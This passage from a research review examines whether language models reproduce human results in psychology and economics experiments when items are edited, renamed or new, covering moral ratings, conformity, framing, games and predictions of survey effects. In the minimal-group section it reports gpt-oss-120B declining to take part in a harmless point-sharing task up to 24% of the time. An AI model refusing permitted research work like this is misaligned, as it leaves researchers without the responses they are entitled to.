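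The models seem to have recognised a famous test and given its usual answer. De Haan and colleagues think it more likely that the models failed because the difference is obvious only to someone who pictures the room. Both explanations could be true, since a model that does not picture the room could miss the difference and treat the scenario as the classic test.

### Thirty pairs of moral scenarios

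False-belief tasks have correct answers, but most simulated experiments ask for opinions, so researchers who edit the items need to collect new human responses. The most informative study of this kind built on a 2023 result from Dillion and colleagues, who compared GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios with people's ratings. The scenarios ranged from yelling at a server to seriously harming someone. The correlation was .95, where 1 is a perfect positive linear relationship. Many readers took this as evidence that models could replace human subjects in some studies.

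Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, took 30 of these scenarios and put them into a common format, in which "Person X" does something. They then edited each one to change its meaning, sometimes by changing a single letter. In one scenario, Person X cuts off a local elder's beard "to shame him", which the edited version changes to "to shave him".

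Each of 374 people in the United States rated either the original scenarios or the edited versions on a scale from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). The researchers warned them that some of the actions would seem bizarre and that surprising words were not errors. They gave the same instructions, along with some example scenarios and ratings, to four models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 70B and Centaur, a version of that Llama model further trained on human responses from 160 experiments. They repeated each query ten times.

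These are the average ratings for seven of the pairs, with the scenarios shortened:

| Original → edited | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Cut off an elder's beard to shame → shave him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Campaigned to free wrongfully → rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| Found a briefcase and tried to locate its owner → key | 3.36 → −0.47 | 3.64 → 3.74 |
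| Set traps to kill stray cats → rats | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |
| Broke → took a wounded fighter's hand to gain information | −2.30 → −1.16 | −3.94 → −2.59 |
| Helped a man in a wheelchair across → into a busy intersection | 3.32 → 1.76 | 3.76 → 3.60 |
| Drove an hour → a second out of their way to collect a friend | 3.14 → 3.01 | 3.78 → 3.76 |

People's average rating switched between positive and negative in eight of the 30 pairs, while GPT-4o-mini's did so in none. Some edits still affected the model's ratings. It rated killing rats much less negatively than killing cats, and taking a hand less negatively than breaking one.

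The wheelchair pair shows why the human ratings are necessary. People gave helping a man into a busy intersection an average rating of 1.76, perhaps because some read "into" as "across" or imagined that the man wanted to go there. Without the human ratings, a researcher might have marked any positive rating from a model as a failure, because the act sounds like endangering him. The last edit hardly affected people's ratings, so a model that ignored it gave a human-like response.

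The next table gives the results for all 30 pairs. The first two columns of figures are correlations between the model's ratings and people's. The third compares each rater's scores for the original and edited versions, and the last gives the average size of the change, in points.

| | Agreement with people, originals | Agreement with people, edited | Originals against edited | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
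| People | – | – | .54 | 2.20 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | .97 | .46 | .89 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | .99 | .53 | .99 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | .99 | .64 | .80 | 1.18 |
| Centaur | .99 | .61 | .83 | 1.25 |

GPT-4o-mini's ratings of the edited scenarios had a correlation of .98 with people's ratings of the originals, but .53 with people's ratings of the edited versions. Centaur's extra training on psychology experiments made little difference, since its results were close to those of the Llama model it was built on.

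### How much of the drop comes from the items

A model could reach the near-perfect agreement seen on the original scenarios just by sorting the actions into good and bad, without judging how good or bad each one is. None of the scenarios is morally neutral. People's averages lie between −3.5 and −2.0 for the 14 bad actions and between 2.4 and 3.4 for the 16 good ones, so a rule that rated every bad action −4 and every good one +4 would have a correlation of .99 with people's ratings.

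The edited versions require finer judgement because most of their average ratings lie between −2 and 2, where small disagreements change the order of the items and lower the correlation. Even a model that understood every edit would probably agree with people less closely than on the original versions, so part of the fall from .99 is due to the test being harder.

A better baseline is how well each model's ratings of the original scenarios predict people's ratings of the edited versions. This is the score the model would have got if it had rated each edited version the same as the original. The baseline and actual scores were .52 and .53 for GPT-4o-mini, .56 and .61 for Centaur, .55 and .64 for Llama, and .51 and .46 for GPT-3.5. The edited text therefore did little or nothing to improve the models' predictions of people's ratings.

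With only 30 items, small differences between these correlations mean little. The 95% confidence interval runs from about .36 to .81 for Llama's .64 and from about .21 to .75 for GPT-4o-mini's .53. The study does not show which of the two is better at following edits. But both intervals lie far below .97, so the drop itself is unlikely to be due to chance.

People also disagreed more about the edited scenarios. The standard deviation of their ratings was about 1.6 points for a typical original and 2.2 for a typical edited version. The average ratings still contain little noise, because about 187 people rated each version. Each average is accurate to within roughly 0.3 points, and that much noise would lower a perfect correlation only to about .99.

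The disagreement matters more for anyone who wants a simulated sample to resemble a population. People's ratings of the campaign to free rightfully convicted prisoners had a standard deviation of 2.93, which means that many approved and many disapproved. GPT-4o-mini's ten ratings had a standard deviation of 0.07, all close to the top of the scale.

### Strange wording and firm verdicts

A model might treat the oddest edits as mistakes despite the instructions, as one model did with the infertile rabbits in the Fibonacci puzzle. In the edited scenarios, one person closes the lift door on "an elderly mosquito", another blocks his wife from leaving Earth, and a third rescues a tree from an injured kitten. Replacing "shame" with "shave" could easily look like a typo.

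This explanation does not fit the more ordinary items, such as trying to find the key to a briefcase or running on the course during a marathon in order to win. In the original marathon scenario, the runner took a shortcut. People rated the honest runner in the edited version 1.22, but GPT-4o-mini gave −3.90, slightly below its rating for the runner who cheated. It also gave 3.81 to someone who pays off debts before buying food for their children, while people gave −0.32.

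GPT-4o-mini's tendency to give strong ratings could explain some of the gap. Its average ratings for the edited scenarios were all at least 1.59 points from zero, whereas people rated many of these scenarios near the middle of the scale. Developers may have trained the model to take clear moral positions, or the rated examples in the prompt may have encouraged strong answers. But if the model had only exaggerated people's judgments, it would still have disapproved of freeing people who were rightfully convicted.

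The prompt asked only for ratings. Without factual questions, such as whether the prisoners were guilty, the study cannot separate misreading from misjudging.

### Differences between models

The evidence is weaker for Llama and Centaur than for the two OpenAI models. Llama and Centaur changed their ratings by more than half as much as people did. Their ratings of the original and edited scenarios were more strongly correlated than people's (.80 and .83, against .54), but the difference was not significant after Schröder and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons.

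Two other results do show a difference between these models and people. Agreement with people's ratings fell from .99 to .64 for Llama and .61 for Centaur, and the fall remained significant after the correction. Schröder and colleagues also fitted a line that predicts the rating of each edited scenario from the rating of its original. If a model responded to edits as people do, one line would fit both the model's ratings and people's. Separate lines fitted significantly better for Llama (p = .007) and for Centaur (p = .003). Both models' ratings changed in response to many of the edits, but not in the way people's ratings did.

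Schröder and colleagues concluded that language models do not simulate human psychology, and advised psychologists not to use them as participants. Four models cannot support a claim about all language models, and among these four, one barely responded to the edits while two responded to many of them. The results better support their narrower advice to check a model against human responses in every new application.

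All four models are also old, and none was built to reason at length before answering. The theory-of-mind results suggest that such reasoning helps with altered items, since Claude's scores on five kinds of alteration rose from 70% to 100% when reasoning was switched on. Moral ratings may not improve as much, because a model can work out the answer to a false-belief task but can't work out from the scenario that Americans rate setting traps for rats at 1.24.

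### Surface matching without recall

Schröder and colleagues predicted their result from the way models learn. Because a model trains on sequences of words, they expect it to respond sensibly to sequences that resemble its training text. They see no similar reason to expect this when a situation resembles the training text only in meaning. GPT-4o-mini's ratings fit this account well. However, GPT-4o-mini partly succeeded with the rats, and Llama's and Centaur's ratings changed more, which shows that wording was not the only influence on these models.

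The results are much weaker evidence of recall. All 30 originals came from published studies, so the models may have trained on them, but Schröder and colleagues did not test for this. They also reworded the originals into the common format before showing them to the models. Agreement with people still stayed at .97 or above, so the models did not need the exact published sentences to match people's ratings.

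The models did not need to know the studies to give these ratings. Most texts about campaigns to release convicted prisoners probably concern miscarriages of justice and describe the campaigners with approval. A model that had learned this association from newspapers would rate the campaign highly whether the prisoners were guilty or innocent, even if its training data contained no psychology experiments. A model that recalled the published ratings would give the same pair of scores.

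New pairs of scenarios could distinguish surface matching from memory of the published originals. A researcher would write both halves of each pair, keep them off the internet, match them to the published pairs in length and strangeness, and collect human ratings for all of them. If a model missed the edits equally often in the new and published pairs, surface matching would be enough to explain its behaviour. If it missed them only in the published pairs, memory of the originals would be the better explanation.

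## The same experiment with new content or new parameters

The edits to the moral scenarios changed only a word or two. Context substitution replaces much more of the text, for example by swapping the lines in Asch's conformity experiment for strings of symbols. A researcher can also move a price rise from a hardware store to a bakery, or keep the story and change the sums of money.

### Telling the model which experiment it is in

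PsyAgentBench, Bose's collection of classic psychology experiments adapted for language models, uses context substitution and also varies whether the prompt names the experiment. The named prompt tells the model, for example, that it is taking part in a replication of the Asch conformity experiment, while the unnamed prompt presents the same task as a routine exercise. Each prompt comes with textbook or invented content and one of three persona settings: no persona, an agreeable person who "values group harmony highly", or a disagreeable one who is comfortable disagreeing with others. Every experiment therefore has 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 versions, with 120 to 160 scored answers per version.

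If an effect appears only when the prompt names the experiment, the task alone is not enough to produce it. If the effect appears with textbook content but not with invented content, it depends on familiar material.

These results are for gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, without a persona. Conformity is the share of answers that followed a group's unanimous wrong choice. For anchoring, framing and sunk cost, 0 means no bias.

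| Experiment | Textbook, unnamed | Textbook, named | Invented, unnamed | Invented, named | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity | 0% | 83.3% | 0% | 39.2% | about 37% |
| Anchoring | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 1.01 | about 0.49 |
| Framing | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.02 | 0.79 | about 0.50 |
| Sunk cost | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | about 0.35 |
| Minimal groups (refusals) | 14.4% | 23.8% | 19.4% | 10.0% | – |

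The human figures come from the original studies or later reviews of them. Bose did not collect new human data for the invented versions.

### Conformity with lines and with strings

gpt-oss-120B never followed the group when the prompt didn't name the study, with either lines or strings. When the prompt named the study, the model often stated the correct answer and then chose the group's answer, so it had not misjudged the lines. Two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, followed the group less than 1% of the time in all four versions.

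gpt-oss-120B never conformed on the line task when the prompt did not name the experiment, which is evidence against simple recall. The prompt contained the textbook task, which should have been enough to trigger recall of the text or the finding, but the model gave the right answer. The PIMMUR audit found that newer models can usually identify conformity studies when asked. If gpt-oss-120B could do so too, its answers did not reflect this until the prompt named the experiment.

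The name may also work as an instruction, since a model that had never read about Asch could take "conformity experiment" as a request to conform. Bose suggests giving a task the wrong name, such as calling the conformity task a study of anchoring, to see whether the model follows the name or the task. Another option is to mention Asch but leave out the word "conformity". A model that still followed the group would probably be drawing on what it knows about Asch.

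The model's 39.2% conformity rate on strings is probably close to Asch's 36.8% only by coincidence. On the lines, where human data exist, the same model conformed more than twice as often as people.

Adding the agreeable persona to the named version produced these rates:

| Model | Lines | Strings | Retained fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.0% | 2.2% | 0.22 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 46.2% | 3.8% | 0.08 |
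| gpt-oss-120B | 96.7% | 85.8% | 0.89 |

Testing Llama 3.3 70B only on lines might have suggested a successful replication, but almost all of the effect disappeared with strings, as one would expect if the model had associated the finding specifically with Asch's lines. The comparison isn't perfect, because the Llama models made errors on up to 10% of the string items even without a group, while gpt-oss-120B made almost none.

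Bose interprets gpt-oss-120B's retained fraction of 0.89, measured with a persona that values group harmony, as a sign of something more general than recall of one experiment. But without that persona, the fraction is only 39.2 ÷ 83.3 = 0.47. A person who values group harmony would agree with the group about strings as readily as about lines, so the higher figure may mostly reflect how well the model follows the persona instruction. The disagreeable persona eliminated conformity in all three models.

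In another experiment, about returning favours, the agreeable participants always agreed to a costly request and the disagreeable ones almost never did, whether or not the other person had done them a favour first. Bose left this experiment out of the main results because the personas determined the answers too strongly for a treatment effect to appear.

### Anchoring, framing and sunk costs

Bose ran the other four experiments only on gpt-oss-120B, so their results may not hold for other models.

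In an anchoring experiment, people see an arbitrary number, the anchor, before they estimate a quantity, and their estimates move towards it. A score of 1 on Bose's index means the participant in effect repeats the anchor. The model ignored the anchor on textbook questions because it knew the answers, much as text-davinci-003 knew the melting point of aluminium. A model reproducing the published finding would have shown anchoring on these questions, especially when the prompt named the study.

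On invented quantities, the model nearly always repeated the anchor. Bose points out that this may be sensible, since the prompt contained no other information about the quantity. People fall between the two extremes, and they anchor even on questions they know something about. Testing whether the model does the same would require questions it can answer only roughly.

In the textbook framing problem, participants choose between two programmes for a disease outbreak, one with a certain outcome and one that is a gamble. People tend to prefer the certain outcome when the text describes lives saved, and the gamble when it describes the same outcomes as deaths. The framing effect is the difference in the share choosing the certain outcome between the two descriptions. When Bose named the study, gpt-oss-120B chose the certain outcome 99.4% of the time when the text described lives saved and 37.5%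 when it described deaths, an effect of 0.62. Without the name, it nearly always chose the certain outcome under both descriptions.

The effect was larger in an invented scenario about logistics failures (0.79) than in the textbook problem (0.62). If the model had been repeating the textbook result, the effect should have been larger in the textbook problem. It may instead have learned a general rule that subjects in framing experiments respond differently to gains and losses, and applied it to the new story. Bose used only one scenario of each kind, so the difference could also come from their details.

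The named effect reversed with the disagreeable persona, to −0.32 on the textbook problem and −0.46 on the invented one. The model may have been producing the opposite of what the experimenter seemed to expect.

Sunk cost bias, the tendency to continue with a failing project because of what one has already spent on it, stayed at or below 0.02 in all 12 versions. The model was told outright that the project had poor prospects and that stopping was more cost-effective, which made the sensible answer easy to find. The result also shows that naming a bias does not always make the model display it. Many texts call this bias the "sunk cost fallacy", so the name might lead a model to avoid it.

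### Refusals in the minimal-group experiment

Psychologists form minimal groups on a trivial basis, such as a preference for paintings by Klee or Kandinsky, and ask members to share out points. People tend to favour their own group. Bose replaced the painters with nonsense names assigned by a coin flip.

The main result was that gpt-oss-120B often declined to take part. Naming the study raised the refusal rate from 14.4% to 23.8% for the painting groups but lowered it from 19.4% to 10.0% for the invented groups. Bose suggests that the name showed the invented-groups task to be a harmless exercise. Either persona reduced the refusal rate to between 0% and 4.4%. Bose's software at first recorded refusals as formatting errors because it did not recognise the curly apostrophe in the model's "can't".

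When the model answered in the named version, with no persona or the agreeable one, it favoured its own group by 0.22 to 0.25 of the points with textbook content and by 0.13 to 0.15 with invented content. The human figure is about 0.35. The model's numbers are hard to interpret because they leave out the refusals. Suppose 24% of simulated participants refuse and the rest show favouritism of 0.22. The average across all participants would be about 0.17 if those who refused would have shared equally, and about 0.29 if they would have shown favouritism of 0.50.

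### Horton's variations on economics experiments

Horton and colleagues changed both the stories and the numbers in several known experiments. In one, a hardware store raises the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 after a storm, and 82% of human subjects called this unfair or very unfair. The researchers translated the question into ten languages and had GPT-4 write ten alternative stories, such as a bakery that raises the price of bread before a holiday, and ten "adversarial" stories that should get people to answer differently. They collected 2,400 answers for each of the three sets, again varying the price and the participant's politics.

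In all three sets, as in the original, right-leaning personas generally judged price rises fairer than left-leaning personas did, although some political labels had different effects when translated. The personas also rated larger price rises as less fair, but the effect was small. Each extra dollar lowered the rating by 0.004 to 0.009 points on a four-point scale, so raising the new price from $16 to $100 would lower it by 0.3 to 0.8 points.

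These results make it unlikely that GPT-4 was only repeating the snow-shovel study. But the pattern that persisted concerns political labels, which the original study did not examine. Text of all kinds associates socialists with opposition to price rises, so a model could produce this pattern from the label alone. GPT-4 also wrote the stories it answered, and the researchers had no human answers to them. People might not judge the adversarial stories differently.

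A second experiment shows that models don't always reproduce the results of a study in their training data. Horton and colleagues gave four models a set of dictator games, in which one player chooses between two ways of dividing money with another. They consider it almost certain that all four had trained on the original 2002 paper. Without personas, the models' choices still differed considerably from the human subjects' choices. Llama 3 70B was more selfish, while the other three tended to choose the larger total.

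The researchers then mixed three personas to fit the human choices. For GPT-4o, the best mixture had 53% who cared only about their own payoff, 37% who cared about the total payoff and 10% who cared about fairness. They applied the mixtures to two-stage games, where the first player can either settle the division or leave it to the second. Across models, the mean squared error fell from 0.182 without personas to 0.094 with them, so the mixtures carried over to games with a different structure. The test does not rule out recall, because the two-stage games came from the same 2002 paper, but recall alone would not explain why the personas helped.

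In another experiment, models acting as employers chose between two applicants for a dishwashing job who differed in experience and wage demands. A minimum wage led the models to hire workers with about one month more experience on average, and a field experiment with real employers found an effect in the same direction. When the prompt also mentioned the typical wage for the job, the effect grew to about three months. Researchers who replace an experiment's story can easily add or remove such a detail without noticing, which will change the size of the effect for reasons unrelated to memory.

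### Rational and human-like answers

In many of these experiments, most people give a different answer from the one economists regard as rational. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, classified 12 models' answers to 16 classic questions as rational, human-like or other.

In one question, you receive $1,000 and choose between another $500 for certain and a 50% chance of another $1,000. In its counterpart, you receive $2,000 and choose between losing $500 for certain and a 50% chance of losing $1,000. The possible final amounts are the same in both. Most people take the certain option in the first question and gamble in the second, so that combination counts as human-like. Taking the certain option both times counts as rational. Any other combination counts as "other", including gambling both times, although someone who likes risk could consistently choose that.

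Six of the questions concerned preferences, such as attitudes to risk, and ten concerned beliefs, such as estimates of probability. As models became larger or newer, their answers changed in opposite directions:

| Model | Preference questions with mostly human-like answers (of 6) | Belief questions with mostly rational answers (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3 | 8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 | 8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5 | 10 |
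| Llama 3 70B | 3 | 5 |

The older Claude 2 gave mostly human-like answers to only one preference question, and Gemini 1.0 Pro gave mostly rational answers to only two belief questions. Bini and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback makes models' preferences more human-like, and that more data and computing power help them form correct beliefs.

Recall could produce the same split. The researchers used the original questions, and textbooks that describe errors about probability usually explain the right answer too. A model could therefore learn the correction for belief questions and the typical human choice for preference questions.

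In another test, the researchers generated 600 new random series of numbers and asked models to forecast the next values. The series differed in persistence, which is the share of one period's deviation from the average that carries over to the next. People tend to overestimate persistence, and so did the smaller models GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash. Their larger counterparts came close to the true value, but they too overestimated persistence when forecasting five periods ahead.

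No model could have memorised these series. The comparison with people is also sounder than in PsyAgentBench, because people had forecast series from the same kind of random process. But the small models might overestimate persistence because they forecast badly, rather than because they have learned people's errors. Telling the larger models what kind of process generated the series made their forecasts more biased, whereas the same information makes no difference to people.

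Telling a model about a bias can have a similar effect to naming the experiment. Bini and colleagues gave models a summary of Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's 1979 paper on decisions under risk and told them to avoid the mistakes it describes. On three related questions, rational answers fell by about 29% and human-like answers rose by about 20%.

### When a missing bias reflects ability

A model that doesn't show a human bias may still know about it, just as someone good at arithmetic can predict a struggling pupil's mistakes without making them. By default, a capable model may simply solve the problem it is given.

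Horton and colleagues' version of a 2024 experiment by Ryan Oprea illustrates this. Participants see 100 closed boxes, some containing money, and state the guaranteed amount they would value as much as the payment from the boxes. In the lottery version, they receive the contents of one random box. In the "mirror" version, they receive the average of all the boxes, so there is no risk. For example, if 10 boxes contain $50 and the rest are empty, the mirror version always pays $5.

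In Oprea's experiment, people overvalued small chances of a gain and undervalued large ones, with a matching pattern for losses. They did so even in the mirror version, where simple arithmetic gives the correct answer. Horton and colleagues used new amounts and 19 probabilities instead of four, and collected 15,200 answers from five models. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku showed the human pattern. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek more often gave the correct average, but clearly showed the human pattern when given a persona that was "very bad at math".

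The three more capable models could therefore produce the bias, even though they did not show it by default. Horton and colleagues doubt that the models were recalling Oprea's paper, because it was recent and the new experiment used different parameters. They also found no published result linking poor mathematical ability to the whole pattern. They conclude that the models probably learned from many examples how people deal with complicated choices.

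A simpler possibility is that a model pretending to be bad at arithmetic guesses values closer to the middle of the range. It might answer $9 when the correct value is $5, and $41 when it is $45, which would produce the human pattern without detailed knowledge of people. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by testing people of differing mathematical ability on the same boxes and comparing the sizes of their errors with the models'.

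Researchers can also make the opposite mistake of crediting a weak model with knowledge of human biases when it has merely failed at the task. In *LLM economicus?*, Ross, Kim and Lo (2024) therefore measured a model's preferences only if it had first passed a competence test. For the Ultimatum Game, a model had to work out how much each player would receive. Six of nine models passed that test, but only GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo passed the gambling test. They then varied the payoffs and estimated each model's preferences from its choices. GPT-4 judged the probabilities of gains more accurately than people do. Every model that passed the test on waiting for money was more impatient than people.

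### Stories and payoffs in games

Games allow a researcher to change the story and the incentives separately. Suppose two players receive 10 points each if both cooperate and 5 each if both defect. If only one cooperates, the cooperator receives S points and the defector T. Multiplying every payoff by the same number, as Han and colleagues did across languages, leaves the game unchanged. Changing S or T can turn it into a different one:

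| | S below 5 | S above 5 |
|---|---|---|
| T above 10 | Prisoner's dilemma: defecting always pays more | Snowdrift: it pays to do the opposite of the other player |
| T below 10 | Stag hunt: it pays to do the same as the other player | Harmony: cooperating always pays more |

In 2024, Lorè and Heydari combined these four games with five stories, including a summit between national leaders, a meeting between two chief executives and a conversation between friends. They ran each of the 20 combinations 300 times with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. GPT-3.5 usually defected, and its choices depended more on the story than on the game. GPT-4's choices depended more on the game, but it treated the prisoner's dilemma much like snowdrift and the stag hunt much like harmony, so it responded mainly to T and largely ignored S. Llama 2 distinguished the games better, though the story also influenced its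 choices. All three models cooperated more in the story about friends.

When GPT-4 explained its choices, it often called the other games a prisoner's dilemma too, which suggests that it recognised a famous game from its general appearance and missed the numbers that made it a different one. Sensitivity to the story is harder to judge, because the description of a game also affects how much people cooperate, and the study had no human players for comparison.

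Changing who can punish whom also shows whether a model responds to incentives. A player dividing money should offer more when the other player can reject the offer (the Ultimatum Game) than when they cannot (the Dictator Game). *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2026) found that only five of ten leading models offered more in the Ultimatum Game. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), players played 100 rounds with either the same partner or changing partners. With changing partners, people cooperated 28.5% of the time, while several open models cooperated more than 80% of the time.

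*Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments* (Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues, 2025) varied the payoffs much more finely. The human data came from more than 500 visitors to a games festival in Barcelona, who played games drawn from 121 combinations of the payoffs S and T. The researchers had three small models play each game 20 times. They called the choices A and B, because words such as "cooperate" and "opponent" led the models to rely on memorised games.

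They compared the cooperation rates with people's and with those in the Nash equilibrium, the standard textbook solution, in which each player makes the best response to the other.

| | Correlation with people | Correlation with the Nash equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Nash equilibrium | 0.78 | – |

Llama therefore predicted people better than the textbook solution did, while Qwen largely played the textbook solution. Teo (2026) argues in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* that all language models should behave like Qwen in famous games. Teo reasons that people deviate from the textbook solution because they can do only limited calculation, whereas models retrieve the solution from their training text and so don't deviate.

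Llama's results contradict this account, and so does some of Teo's own evidence. Teo cites a study in which GPT-3.5 cooperated 65% of the time in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, compared with 37% for people. The textbook solution is to defect, so the model departed from it more often than people did.

Llama's close match also depended on how the researchers obtained its answers. When they asked only for a choice, its decisions looked almost random. The human pattern appeared after they asked for step-by-step reasoning and used Qwen to discard answers with logical errors. They had also revised the instructions repeatedly until the models gave plausible answers. The results from the 121 games therefore do not show how well this procedure would have predicted people if the researchers had fixed it in advance.

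For that reason, the researchers also ran Llama on 320 new combinations of S and T, and published a plan to have people play the same games. They argue that Llama could not have memorised results for these games, because no one had played them in the original experiment. Until people play them, nobody knows whether Llama's predictions are right.

A human test should also include a simpler competitor. The team that ran the festival experiment had sorted its players into five types:

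| Type | Share of players | Cooperates when |
|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 20% | T is below 10 |
| Pessimist | 21% | S is above 5 |
| Envious | 30% | S is at least as large as T |
| Trustful | 17% | Always |
| Undefined | 12% | At random |

In a new game with S = 15 and T = 18, the pessimists (21%), the trustful (17%) and half of the undefined players (6%) would cooperate, for a total of 44%. If Llama's predictions for the new games were no better than predictions made this way, the social information in five short rules would be enough to explain its match with people.

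## Experiments the model could not have seen

Llama's 320 new games are one example of experiments whose human results a model could not have seen. To get such experiments, researchers can use studies that became public after the model's training cutoff, use unpublished studies, or run new ones.

### Where unseen experiments come from

Recent studies are the easiest to use, since somebody has already collected the human data. A study counts as unseen only if the model's training cutoff came before anything about the result became public, which can happen years before a journal publishes it. A study published in 2023 may have circulated as a working paper since 2020, so a model with a 2021 cutoff could have trained on it. The researcher also has to turn off web search, because otherwise the model could look up the result. Testing newer models may require newer studies, since a study that GPT-4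 could not have seen may well be in the training data of models released in 2026.

Unpublished studies stay usable for longer. They probably also include more experiments that found no effect, so they can test whether a model predicts null results. But parts of an unpublished study may be public. Researchers who preregister a study write down its hypotheses and planned analysis before they collect data, and many post the plan online. A model could have trained on the plan, though not on the result.

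Running a new study gives the most control, because the researcher can write the materials and store the model's predictions before recruiting people. Rotem Monsa and colleagues at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem did this with personality questionnaires, as the Taiwanese news service 台灣產經新聞網 reported in *研究發現 ChatGPT 能在受試者參加前 預測人格測試結果* (2026). GPT-4 wrote one questionnaire from the section on personality disorders in DSM-5, a standard psychiatric manual, and another from astrology books. It then predicted the average answers and the correlations between questions. When 600 adults filled in both questionnaires, their answers were close to the predictions.

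The astrology questionnaire is the more informative of the two. Astrologers group traits by star sign and element, but traits from the same group did not reliably correlate in the human sample. If GPT-4 had based its predictions on astrology books, it should have predicted that they would. Its predicted correlations were instead close to the human ones, so it probably used other information about people. However, the study did not test treatment effects, and GPT-4's training data must have included many similar personality questions.

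### GPT-4 and 70 survey experiments

Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments*, which *Nature* published in July. They collected 70 preregistered survey experiments run on nationally representative US samples, with 119,330 participants and 469 effects in total. In a typical survey experiment, some participants read a short text, such as a political message, and all participants answer questions about their attitudes or intentions.

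For each experiment, GPT-4 received descriptions of hypothetical Americans together with the text and the questions, and estimated how those people would answer. The researchers then compared the simulated answers across conditions. For instance, if average support for a policy were 3.9 with a message and 3.6 without it, the predicted effect would be 0.3. The main score is the correlation between the predicted effects and the effects found in the human experiments.

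In *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) reanalysed the team's released predictions and found that the correlation was strong, at 0.81, for the 156 comparisons on which the original researchers had stated a hypothesis.

Many of the studies were published after GPT-4's training cutoff, so Ashokkumar and colleagues could separately check the ones that had not been published or posted by then. The correlation remained high. In a 2024 working paper, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues made the same comparison using an earlier version of the archive with 476 effects. They reported correlations of 0.85 for all studies and 0.90 for the unpublished ones.

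If GPT-4 had been recalling the results, its predictions should have correlated far less with the measured effects in the unseen studies. They did not, and this is the strongest single piece of evidence that models can predict average treatment effects for experiments that were not in their training data.

Recall may still have made a difference even if the correlation is higher on unseen studies, because a correlation also depends on how much the effects vary. Suppose a model's predictions miss the true effects by about 0.05 standard deviations in every study. If the effects have a standard deviation of 0.10, the correlation is about 0.89, but if they have a standard deviation of 0.05, it is about 0.71. A model could therefore predict unseen studies slightly less accurately and still get a higher correlation on them. Also comparing the average error on seen and unseen studies would help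 to detect this.

Ashokkumar and colleagues also found high correlations for well-known open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so the result is not peculiar to GPT-4. The comparison rules out exposure only for models with an early enough training cutoff. The archive is now public, so future models may train on it.

### What the human forecasters add

GPT-4's predictions were about as accurate as the averaged guesses of many Americans, who had presumably not read the studies either. This makes GPT-4's score less remarkable. It also shows that ordinary knowledge of other people is enough to predict the results of many of these experiments, so a model could do well without having memorised them.

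GPT-4 and the human forecasters do not make all the same mistakes. Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology who wrote a commentary on the *Nature* paper, points out that GPT-4's predictions and the human forecasts were more accurate combined than either was alone.

An earlier study, *Can large language models help predict results* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024), also found parity with experts. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were asked to forecast the findings of a large experiment on emotions, gender and how people perceive one another, without playing the participants. The correlation with the actual effects was 0.89 for GPT-4, 0.87 for 119 human experts and 0.07 for GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5's low score shows that the task required more than fluency. But all the effects came from one project, so a model that understood its main idea could get many of them right.

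### A perfect ranking with every effect doubled

GPT-4's predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones. A correlation does not measure this difference, as an invented example with four messages shows. Effects are in standard deviations.

| Message | Effect in people | Model's prediction | Size of the model's error | Size of the error if the prediction is always zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
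| A | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| D | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The model ranks the messages perfectly, and its predictions have a correlation of 1.0 with the human results. But its errors are the same size as they would be if it had predicted that no message would have any effect.

Whether this matters depends on the use. A campaign that wants the best message could use the model, which would correctly choose D. A researcher using it to decide how many people to recruit for a test of message C would recruit far too few. Detecting the real effect of 0.20 with the usual 80% probability takes about 400 people per condition. The predicted effect of 0.40 would require only about 100, which would give the researcher about a 29% chance of detecting the real effect.

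GPT-4's actual errors look much like those in the table. Shao and colleagues found that its predictions had a mean squared error 10% lower than predicting zero every time. When they shrank the predictions for each study by a factor estimated from the other studies, the reduction rose to 66%. Most of the error therefore came from the predictions being too large, which human data from other experiments can correct.

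Shao and colleagues also tested how often a prediction was statistically equivalent to the human result. A prediction passed if the 90% confidence interval for its error lay entirely between −0.20 and 0.20 standard deviations. GPT-4 passed on 58 of the 156 comparisons, but predicting zero every time would have passed on 72.

This happens because many real effects are small. If the human effect is 0.05 with a standard error of 0.05, the interval around the error of a zero prediction extends to 0.05 + 1.645 × 0.05 ≈ 0.13, which is well inside the margin. A model can pass on such a comparison without responding to the treatment. The zero prediction also passed in 42 of the 58 comparisons that GPT-4 passed, and failed in the other 16. A model with the same amount of random noise but no response to treatments would be expected to pass only 1.58 comparisons that the zero prediction failed, so GPT-4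 did have information about the effects.

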